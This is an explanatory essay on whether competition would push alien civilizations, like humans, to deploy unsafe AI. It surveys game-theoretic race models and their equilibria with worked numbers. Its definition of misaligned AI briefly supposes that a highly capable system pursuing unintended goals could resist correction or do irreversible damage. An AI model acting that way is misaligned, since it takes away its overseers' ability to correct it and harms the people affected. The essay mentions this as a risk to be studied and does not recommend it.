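# Would Alien Civilizations Also Race to Build Unsafe AI? Competition and Coordination Failure as General Features of Technological Societies

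## The claim and the ideas behind it

Companies and governments are competing to build powerful artificial intelligence (AI), and some of the people involved think the competition pushes them to move before they know how to do so safely. If competition leads humans to deploy AI too early, would other intelligent species do the same? Nobody has observed another technological civilization, meaning a society able to build advanced machines, including AI. Any answer therefore has to come from general theory about how rivals behave and from what people know about life and societies on Earth.

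The race among humans is easy to document. In 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks, which he described as necessary to win. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, instead asked developers to pace the frontier, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes as slowing AI development "to give AI safety research and institutions time to catch up". A philosophy teacher reports in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* that many students, once they understand the case for worrying about superintelligent machines, ask why anyone is still building them; a common answer is rivalry.

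A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Developers train a modern system until its behavior looks right, rather than writing its goals down line by line, and more than one underlying goal can produce behavior that looks right in training. An unintended goal is a nuisance in a weak system, but a system that outperforms people at most kinds of work and acts on its own could resist correction or do irreversible damage. Unsafe deployment means putting a system into use before its makers have good grounds for ruling this out. A developer who accepts a 10 percent chance of disaster will probably avoid one. The argument about races is about why a developer would accept that risk when another year of work might reduce it to 2 percent.

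### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model of this pressure. Suppose an actor and its rival are both developing AI, and each can either race or hold back to work on safety. In each cell below, the first number is how good the outcome is for the actor, and the second is how good it is for the rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
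|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Actor races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gets the actor 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Racing is better in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

Mutual racing here is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either side can improve its outcome from 3 to 4 by racing. The result is a coordination failure, an outcome that every party likes less than another they could have reached together. Situations that lead to such failures are collective-action problems, which the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* defines, in its section "Collective Action Problems", as those in which intelligent agents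 act rationally and in their own interest but still "collectively produce outcomes that none of them wants".

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the players need not be selfish, since agents with any goals can face the dilemma if their goals differ and the payoffs fall in this order. It also notes that each player has to know only its own payoffs, and doesn't have to understand the other's mind or measure the other's gains on the same scale as its own. The dilemma therefore doesn't depend on greed, fear or any other feature of human psychology, which matters when the players may not be human.

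### The argument in steps

The case for expecting the same race elsewhere has six premises.

1. Several independent actors can build the technology.
2. Being first pays.
3. Precautions cost speed.
4. A rival's success is worth less to an actor than its own.
5. No one can enforce an agreement to go slowly.

From these it follows that the actors choose less safety than all of them would like. The argument then leaves Earth:

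6. Most technological civilizations meet conditions 1 to 5.

So most technological civilizations deploy AI with too little safety.

Economists and AI researchers have built the first half of this argument into many models. In the best-known one, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team cuts back on safety to improve its chance of winning the race, which encourages the others to do the same (as summarized in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, 2021). *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) contains a starker model of two competing economies, each with a security score equal to its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment work slows the growth of capability, so an economy that pauses for safety falls behind, and both end up doing as little alignment work as they can get away with. But the score has no term for disaster. Actors who care only about relative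 position will of course neglect safety, and the open question is what they do when a disaster would hurt them too.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the danger of racing in its model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Two countries each choose a baseline path or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets to AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Compared with both staying on the baseline path, a country that accelerates alone therefore gains an expected (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c.

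For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, the gain from breaking away is 2. If both countries hold back, each expects 6.

- If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone expects 7. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the other does, and both countries finish with 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma.
- If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone expects 5, which is worse than the 6 it already had. Mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium. So is mutual acceleration, because once the rival has accelerated both countries pay c anyway, and holding back only lowers the chance of winning.

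Game theorists call the case with the higher cost a coordination game. The two countries can settle on either outcome, depending largely on what each expects the other to do.

The five conditions are not quite enough to establish the conclusion, because they fix the direction of each pressure but not its size. The advantage of racing must also exceed the extra danger that the racer brings on itself. The fourth condition illustrates this. A country that valued its rival's success as much as its own would have A equal to B, and no reason to accelerate if doing so added any danger. The less it wants its rival to win, the more danger it will accept.

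Other models support this, with different thresholds. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an unsafe developer moves faster but may lose everything. If two developers must each commit to being always safe or always unsafe, and the risk of losing everything is below about 51 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to be unsafe. Between 51 and 92 percent, both being unsafe and both being safe are equilibria, and above 92 percent only both being safe is. The same payoffs imply that when the risk is under about 13 percent, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones, so racing is not a failure from their point of view. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose their speed at every moment. Under some conditions perpetual racing is the only equilibrium, and under others the firms might settle on either racing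 or pacing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, finds that players always deploy AGI earlier than would be best for them jointly. In its model, the players choose when to deploy, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe harms all of them equally. A player comparing going first with going second faces the same catastrophic loss either way, so that loss doesn't affect the choice. Abraham and colleagues find more room for restraint because in their game two countries avoid the loss altogether if both hold back. Whether fear of disaster slows a race therefore depends on whether the rivals believe that joint restraint is possible or think that someone will deploy regardless.

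Not every safety problem is a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI-safety scenarios built on standard games, models capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a game in which each party does best by cooperating if the others do too.

### Three strengths of "universal"

Someone who calls the race universal could mean any of three things. The weakest claim is a theorem that rivals will race if they face payoffs like those in the first table, choose on the basis of those payoffs, and have no binding agreement. A stronger claim is that most technological civilizations face such payoffs when AI comes within reach. The strongest is that there are almost no exceptions. Something close to the strongest claim would have to be true for AI disasters to explain why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilizations, since even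 a few that avoided disaster might spread far enough to be noticed.

The theorem is as certain as anything in mathematics, and it holds on every planet. Because it holds everywhere, it is no evidence of how many civilizations are in the situation it describes. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing the game theorist Kevin Zollman on Preposterous Universe, compared game theory to arithmetic and said it cannot be right or wrong, only useful or not in a given situation. Premise 6 is a claim about the situations civilizations face, so only facts about biology, technology and institutions could support it.

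It is also a demanding claim, because a civilization has to meet all five conditions at once. Suppose each condition holds in 80 percent of technological civilizations. If the conditions are independent, all five hold together in only 33 percent. At 95 percent each, the joint figure is 77 percent, and reaching 99 percent would require each condition to hold in about 99.8 percent of cases. The conditions are probably not independent. A world with many rival powers, for instance, is also likely to lack anyone who can enforce agreements among them, and such links raise the joint figure. The theorem is true whatever the joint figure is, and with 80 percent for each condition that figure could be anywhere from zero, if the exceptions never overlap, to 80 percent, if they coincide completely.

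Two kinds of society might be exceptions. A hive mind, a hypothetical group whose members form one decision-maker, would have no separate actors to race each other if it covered the whole civilization. A singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could enforce a slow pace. Even without rivals, either could still build a misaligned AI by mistake. Premises 1 to 5 describe one route to unsafe deployment and don't rule out others.

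The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives a reason to doubt a third hope, that a wiser or cleverer species would see the danger and avoid it. It argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding disaster in the Cuban Missile Crisis, because some obstacles have little to do with bargaining skill. Two parties may face several possible settlements, none of which could be improved for one side without hurting the other, and each may hold out for the one it prefers. Intelligence alone does not determine which they should pick. This makes it harder to blame coordination failure on human stupidity, but it shows only that intelligent agents *can* fail in this way, not how often they would.

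### The popular case for generality

Many readers know the idea from *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) about how competition makes everyone give up things they value. Alexander calls this process Moloch, borrowing the name of an ancient god of child sacrifice from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Competitors for some prize get a chance to gain ground by sacrificing something else. Those who take it prosper and the rest fall behind. Once everyone has taken it, their relative positions are roughly what they were before, but they have all lost what they sacrificed.

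Alexander gives fourteen examples, and in two of them the competitors are not human. In one, a few rats land on an island full of food and have time to spare for art. They multiply until food is short, and then the rats that give up art to spend more time foraging displace the ones that don't. In the other, cancer cells outgrow their neighbors until they kill the body they live in. No rat or cell has to want or foresee the result. These two cases are the strongest part of the essay on the question of aliens, since they suggest that competition for limited resources is enough to start the process. But the examples are weak evidence of how common such traps are, because Alexander chose cases where competition had gone wrong.

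Alexander does ask why the world is not already much worse, and lists four things that hold the process off.

- Excess resources: in a time of plenty, creatures can afford habits that a harder contest would weed out.
- Physical limits: even the cruelest slave owner has to let slaves eat and sleep, or they stop working.
- What Alexander calls utility maximization: some contests reward serving people, as when a coffee grower has to please customers and attract workers.
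- Coordination: governments, guilds and social codes combine an agreement with some means of enforcing it.

Each of the four can be read as a way for one of the numbered premises to fail. If physical limits keep a reckless developer from getting far ahead, precautions put a careful developer at little disadvantage. If customers refuse unsafe products, caution may even help a developer win. Effective coordination contradicts premise 5. Alexander expects technology to weaken the first three, and thinks it could either strengthen coordination or make it impossible. He ends the essay hoping for a single power strong enough to suppress all competition.

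Critics have answered that this is too bleak. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi says the list of restraints is incomplete. He thinks people who despair are treating ordinary competition as nearly perfect, so that everyone must eventually make any sacrifice that brings an advantage. Real competition is usually less intense. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* traces the pessimism to an apparent assumption that everyone is completely selfish, and suggests that the conclusion would change if people were only 95 percent selfish.

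The first table allows a rough check on that figure. If its numbers are amounts on a common scale and each actor adds 5 percent of its rival's payoff to its own, then against a rival that holds back, racing is worth 4.05 and holding back 3.15, so the actor still races. Holding back becomes the better choice only when the weight on the rival's payoff exceeds 50 percent. A small weight therefore doesn't change the choice here, although it could in a milder dilemma where breaking away gains less. How much weight rivals give to one another's welfare depends on the species and its institutions, and game theory does not fix it at the human level.

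## Mathematical models of a race to build dangerous AI

In the prisoner's dilemma a developer either races or holds back, but real developers can take more or less care, and the danger of a race depends on how much care they give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a matter of degree, and several later papers have extended or revised its model.

### The basic model

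Suppose that n teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ and is independent of the other teams' capabilities. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' projects don't affect the risk.

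A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much recklessness helps a team. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. When μ is 1, this equals the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams, so recklessness can make up for almost any lack of skill. When μ is 10, the gap is 10, so skill decides most races and recklessness gains little.

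In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers at the time were in roughly this position, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every team then faces the same choice, so in a symmetric equilibrium all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

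- The cut helps if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The chance of this is ε/μ. Winning is then worth s to the team, because its AI succeeds with probability s, while a rival's win would have been worth s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- The cut hurts if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The chance of disaster is then higher by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

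In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, since otherwise the team would cut further or restore some of its precautions. So se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, this comes to 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions.

When μ = 1, two teams with maximum enmity each choose s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the chance to 60 percent for five teams and to zero for two.

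The teams gain nothing by giving up safety, because they all cut it by the same amount and each still wins one time in n. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives a team's expected payoff in this model as s/n + (n − 1)(1 − e)s/n. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, this is 1/4, compared with 1/2 if both took full precautions. Extra teams add to the danger because they make a team less likely to win without cutting safety, which is the case where its own cut only hurts it. The chance that a small cut of ε turns defeat into victory stays at ε/μ for any number of teams.

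### How much goodwill is enough

Under the formula, every team takes full precautions if e is at or below μ/n. With μ = 1, that means an enmity of 0.5 or less for two teams, 0.2 for five and 0.05 for twenty. So two rivals who each regard the other's victory as half as bad as a disaster would take no risks to win, even though each would much rather win. If μ is at least as large as n, even teams with maximum enmity take full precautions, because skipping them hardly improves their chances of winning.

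In this model, e is the ratio of what a team loses if a rival wins to what it loses if there is a disaster. A country that expected to lose a tenth as much from defeat as from extinction would have an e of 0.1, however much it disliked its rival. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) points out that enmity also depends on the prize. A state loses little by coming second in building a new fighter jet, even to a bitter rival, but it may lose its security by coming second in building a decisive weapon. Because e is measured relative to the loss from a disaster, a worse disaster has the same effect in the equations as a lower e. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that when loss of control would be harmful enough, pausing can be in each state's own interest. Close genetic relatedness between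 rivals might also lower e.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. A species whose teams felt this way would race harder than any of these figures suggest.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

The threshold depends on the teams' ignorance of capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's.

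When a team knows only its own capability, x, the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team has little to lose by dropping its precautions, because they matter only if it wins, and it seldom does. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the formula becomes x/2. The strongest possible team chooses 1/2, the same as if it knew nothing, and every weaker team chooses less. The winner's capability is 2/3 on average, so its average safety level is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3, compared with 1/2 when teams know nothing.

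When every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two strongest teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up will not try to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ is larger than e. With two teams and μ = 1, the average gap is 1/3, so at e = 1 the chance of disaster is again 2/3.

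The formulas for the three cases give the following chances of disaster when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The third row bears most directly on whether moderate goodwill is enough. Two teams with an enmity (e) of 0.5 are perfectly safe if they don't know how capable they are. If they find out, the danger returns, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks that an uninformed team would not. With public information, lower enmity still helps a great deal, and at e = 0.1 the chance of disaster is about 10 percent. That chance reaches zero only when e does, because the two teams may always turn out to be nearly equal in capability.

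When each team knows only its own capability, the formula shows the risk for two teams falling only toward one third as enmity approaches zero. This limit comes from the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck affect who wins, and in their version teams with private information become fully careful as enmity disappears.

As μ grows, public knowledge of capabilities becomes more dangerous than private knowledge. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anything, 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. With private knowledge, the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens. It is more common for the other team to be close behind, which is enough to make the winner reckless when capabilities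 are public.

All these teams choose only once. Knowledge can do more good when rivals can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat that a rival will start racing can keep each firm at a safe pace. But if a firm can hide new models until it deploys them, it can build up a lead before the other responds. At intermediate levels of risk, the two firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay before deployment is short. The one-shot model can represent how openness may make a race worse by revealing that it is close, but not how openness may allow rivals to slow down because each can see that the other has done so.

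### Decisive races and dangerous losers

A research group can be slightly better than its rival and still lose because the rival happened to try the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues include this kind of luck in their model of a race between two states, using a number, m, that they call decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10 and 99 percent when m is 50. As m grows without limit, their model becomes the 2013 model.

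Decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, and as m approaches zero both states take full precautions. The 2013 model, in which the higher score always wins, is therefore close to a worst case in this respect. The effect of public information also depends on m. With the values that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot (μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), publishing capabilities raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it when m is below that. They suggest that races are less decisive early on, when nobody is sure which methods will work, and become more decisive as the remaining steps become clear. A civilization might therefore take precautions for a long time and then abandon them near the end of the race.

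*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a harsher conclusion about decisive contests. Each player in its model chooses how far to loosen the restraints on its technology, and a catastrophe follows if anyone passes a danger point whose position nobody knows. If the contest is decisive enough, every player drops all restraint, even when victory is worth very little compared with the loss from a catastrophe. This is consistent with the 2013 model, because Polborn's players are equal apart from the restraint they choose. That corresponds to a μ of almost zero, which makes the threshold μ/n almost zero too. A small amount of goodwill therefore protects rivals only if something other than recklessness helps to decide who wins.

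The 2013 model also leaves out the danger from losing projects, which can cause an accident before anyone has won and may still release something harmful after finishing second. Emery-Xu and colleagues make overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions. With two states, no information on capability, μ = 1 and a very decisive race, giving winner and loser equal weight lowers the safety level at enmity e = 1 from 1/2 to 1/4. The highest enmity at which both states take full precautions falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Safety falls because each state's precautions slow only that state, while some of the benefit now goes to a rival whose success it resents.

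### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time, so one side can fall behind and later catch up. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

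When enmity, e, is low enough, both states wait for that level and there is no disaster. Stafford and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, this happens if e times p is no more than 2d. Here p is the chance that one attempt with the weaker version ends the race, in victory or disaster, and d is the chance that such an attempt causes a disaster when the state understands that version well. If p is 10 percent and d is 1 percent, both states wait as long as enmity is no more than 0.2. If d is higher, rivals with more enmity will wait too, because the danger discourages them.

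When rivals are more hostile, the risk depends on who is ahead. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to its rival, waits until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a highly hostile laggard that is capable enough to have a real chance deploys technology it doesn't yet understand, because it expects to lose otherwise. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from technology it understood better, and the danger would fall.

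Safety research can increase the risk of a disaster in this model. In one example with e = 0.3, both states use their most powerful versions at every stage if each such attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, neither state uses its most powerful version until it has mastered the technology. An advance that cut the risk of an attempt from 21 percent to 16 percent could therefore make the race as a whole more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, and the effect fades once a technology is safe enough that the states would deploy it anyway. Where the game has several equilibria, they report the least dangerous one, so their figures assume that the rivals coordinate as well as the rules of the game allow.

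### Near prizes and distant ones

People often cooperate with those who have cooperated with them, and this reciprocity can sustain restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, ask whether it can also do so in a race. In their model, developers must complete a number of rounds to win a large prize, and they earn a small benefit in each round. A careless developer works v times as fast as a careful one but has probability p of losing its gains in a disaster. Some developers are always careful, some are always careless, and others are careful in the first round and then copy their rival's previous choice. Strategies that earn more spread through the population by imitation.

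When the prize is only a few rounds away, it outweighs everything else. Two developers split the prize whether both are careful or both are careless, but the careless pair reaches it v times as fast and keeps it with probability 1 − p. Carefulness is therefore better for the group if (1 − p)v < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/v.

The condition is stricter if carefulness has to spread by imitation. In a population split evenly between careful and careless developers, a careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one, for an average of a quarter. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful one and half against another careless one, for an average of three quarters, which is then multiplied by (1 − p)v. Carefulness therefore spreads only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

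If carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the group does better with safety once the risk of disaster passes 33 percent, but safety spreads only when the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off without it. In a simulation with a risk of 75 percent, careless developers make up 81 percent of the population.

Copying the rival doesn't help here, because a developer that is careful in the first round immediately falls behind a careless one and has too few rounds left to catch up. When the prize is very distant, losing one round hardly matters, and most of the rewards come from the small benefits along the way. With a million rounds and the same 75 percent risk, careless developers fall to between 13 and 20 percent of the population. Copying works particularly well when outsiders can't reliably detect unsafe work,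 but always being careful is better when detection is good.

A civilization whose members are good at reciprocity could therefore cooperate through centuries of ordinary technological progress and still fail to cooperate when a decisive prize comes within reach. Believing that the prize is close can have the same effect as its being close. Han and colleagues warn that announcing the imminent arrival of AGI might speed up the race and weaken precautions.

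### Does a larger number of rivals make things worse?

In the 2013 model, adding teams usually raises the danger, but it can lower it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. A larger field makes the winner more likely to be highly capable, and highly capable teams can be careful and still win. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five.

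In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to bring catastrophe. Once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value to firms of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win.

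A firm can rationally stay in a race that it wishes had never started. In an invented example, five firms are racing, the prize is worth 10 to the winner, and every firm, racing or not, loses 40 in a catastrophe. If all five race, the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent. Each firm expects 1.5 from its one-in-five chance of a safe win and −10 from the catastrophe, for a total of −8.5. If one firm drops out while the other four continue, and the risk falls only to 24 percent, that firm expects −9.6, so it does better by staying in.

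Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the chance of catastrophe below the same market size and raises it above. According to UChicago Harris, when there are few competitors, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as on speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons why labs go too fast. Each lab wants to arrive before its rivals, and each ignores the danger it imposes on them. Gan's illustrative scenario runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4 percent. The contest for the prize accounts for roughly 65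 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. If full speed instead carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 44 percent. Removing the prize for being first would therefore solve only part of the problem, because each lab would still ignore the danger it imposes on the others. Gan also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs.

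In Polborn's model, by contrast, two is the most dangerous number of competitors, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, and additional players make everyone more restrained. In the 2013 model, the chance that a small cut in safety changes the winner doesn't depend on the number of teams, whereas in Polborn's it falls as players join, because one player among many gains less from a slight improvement. Each player also risks its own survival, and that potential loss doesn't shrink as the field grows. The number of rivals is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one knows how the prize and the risk depend on each player's choices.

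The makeup of the group can matter more than its size. In Polborn's model, all players exercise the same restraint in equilibrium, and the player who values victory most limits how strict it can be. If that player would break a strict standard, its rivals have no reason to keep to it, because they would still bear the risk and would also lose the contest. On a planet with many careful developers, one reckless developer could therefore lead the rest to abandon a strict standard.

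### From the models to a general law

Like the prisoner's dilemma, these models don't depend on human psychology. The developers in Han and colleagues' model don't even have to reason about their rivals, because careless strategies can spread through imitation alone.

But the models can't show how common dangerous races are. Their results depend on the number of rivals, their enmity, how decisive the race is and how much caution slows a team down, none of which can be derived mathematically. The basic model gives an 80 percent chance of disaster for five teams with maximum enmity, and no chance for two teams with half that enmity.

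Some of these quantities may vary less between planets than others. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking (μ). If every civilization must solve similar problems to build AI, skipping precautions may save a similar amount of work everywhere. But μ also reflects how far apart the developers are in skill and resources, and that gap depends on a civilization's history. The number of developers and the enmity between them depend on its biology and institutions.

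More rivals, more information or a closer race can each raise or lower the danger. But Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, and Stafford and colleagues all find that greater enmity, meaning a greater loss when a rival wins, never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous. Enmity is therefore probably the most useful single fact for predicting how dangerous a race between aliens would be.

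Putting realistic-looking numbers into a model doesn't settle how common races are. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research on more capable AI, then chooses the strength of the contest that would lead them to do so. This is a reasonable way to work out what drives a race already under way, but it can't show that rivals elsewhere would start one. When Gan shortens the period to less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed behavior.

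Several of these models share a rarely noticed assumption that any team can be perfectly safe if it goes slowly enough. In the 2013 model, a team can always choose perfect safety (s = 1). In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms face no danger while they stay within a safety threshold that advances by itself. Stafford and colleagues make the highest level of knowledge risk-free, although they also try a version without this assumption and get broadly similar results about who takes risks and when. In Gan's scenario, some danger remains even at the coordinated pace, and Gan notes that slowing down isn't always safer. If having capable AI in use creates a constant danger throughout the transition, a slower transition means more exposure.

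The 2013 model also has no option of leaving AI unbuilt. Some team always wins, and the risk of disaster depends on how careful that team was. Because the model allows perfect safety, a team with no rivals would choose s = 1, so rivalry accounts for all the danger in the model. If the best possible precautions instead left a 30 percent chance of disaster, ending the race could reduce the risk only to 30 percent, and a civilization with only one developer would face the same risk if it went ahead.

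## When rivals have reasons to hold back

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A small change in the payoffs can make restraint the better choice when the rival also holds back. This happens if mutual restraint is worth 4 instead of 3 and an actor that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, perhaps because it may lose control of the AI it rushed to build.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
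|---|---|---|
| **Actor holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Actor races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game is a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau that *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applies to relations between states. In the story, a group of hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

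The game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q + (1 − q), or 1 + 3q, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is better if q is more than 1/2. So two actors who both like mutual restraint best can still end up racing if each thinks the other will probably race.

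In the game of chicken, named after a contest between drivers who head straight at each other, the worst outcome for both players is that neither gives way. For example, each might score 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer scores 4 and its rival 2. Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so holding back is better only if the rival is more than 50 percent likely to race. A reputation for caution therefore encourages the rival to race. Jervis notes that a player gains by convincing the other that it will never back down, and may even pretend not to understand the situation. An AI race would resemble chicken if one hurried project were fairly safe but two at once were almost certain to end in disaster.

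### Does the danger turn the race into a stag hunt?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) starts with an ordinary arms race between two players. A player loses one unit by building weapons, and a player that builds alone takes ten units from the other, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, everyone loses ten units for certain. No player that understood this would build, whatever its rival did.

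Between these extremes, building brings disaster only some of the time. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Other player refrains | Other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player refrains** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Player builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A lone builder gives up one unit for an even chance of gaining or losing ten, which is worse than not building. But if the other player is going to build, it is better to build too. The game has become a stag hunt, as it does under Grace's rules whenever the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 percent. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it nobody should build. Grace made up the payoffs to show that the type of game depends on the danger, so the percentages don't apply to real AI.

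Players may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists, because each has to be confident enough that the other will refrain. The greater the danger, the less confidence they need. When the chance of disaster is 50 percent, a player in this game should refrain only if it is more than 80 percent sure that the other will. That threshold drops to 50 percent when the chance of disaster is 60 percent, and to about 13 percent when it is 80 percent.

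*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* states the threshold more generally. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a disaster and p the chance that the winner's AI causes one. A player that races alone expects (1 − p)W − pD, compared with 0 if nobody races. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium when p is greater than W/(W + D). The threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

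The harm of losing to a rival doesn't appear in this formula, because nobody loses if nobody races, but it does affect how much the players need to trust each other. Suppose that W = 1, D = 9 and p = 20 percent, and that each player has an even chance of winning if both race. If the harm of losing is 1, a player should hold back when it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If losing is as bad as a disaster, at 9, it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. The harm of losing can't turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the equilibrium where both hold back much harder to reach.

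One commenter on the essay objected that W may be very large for the individual decision-makers, since superintelligence could let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Leaders who think this way might accept a gamble that is bad for everyone else. This motive would probably be weaker in a species that barely aged.

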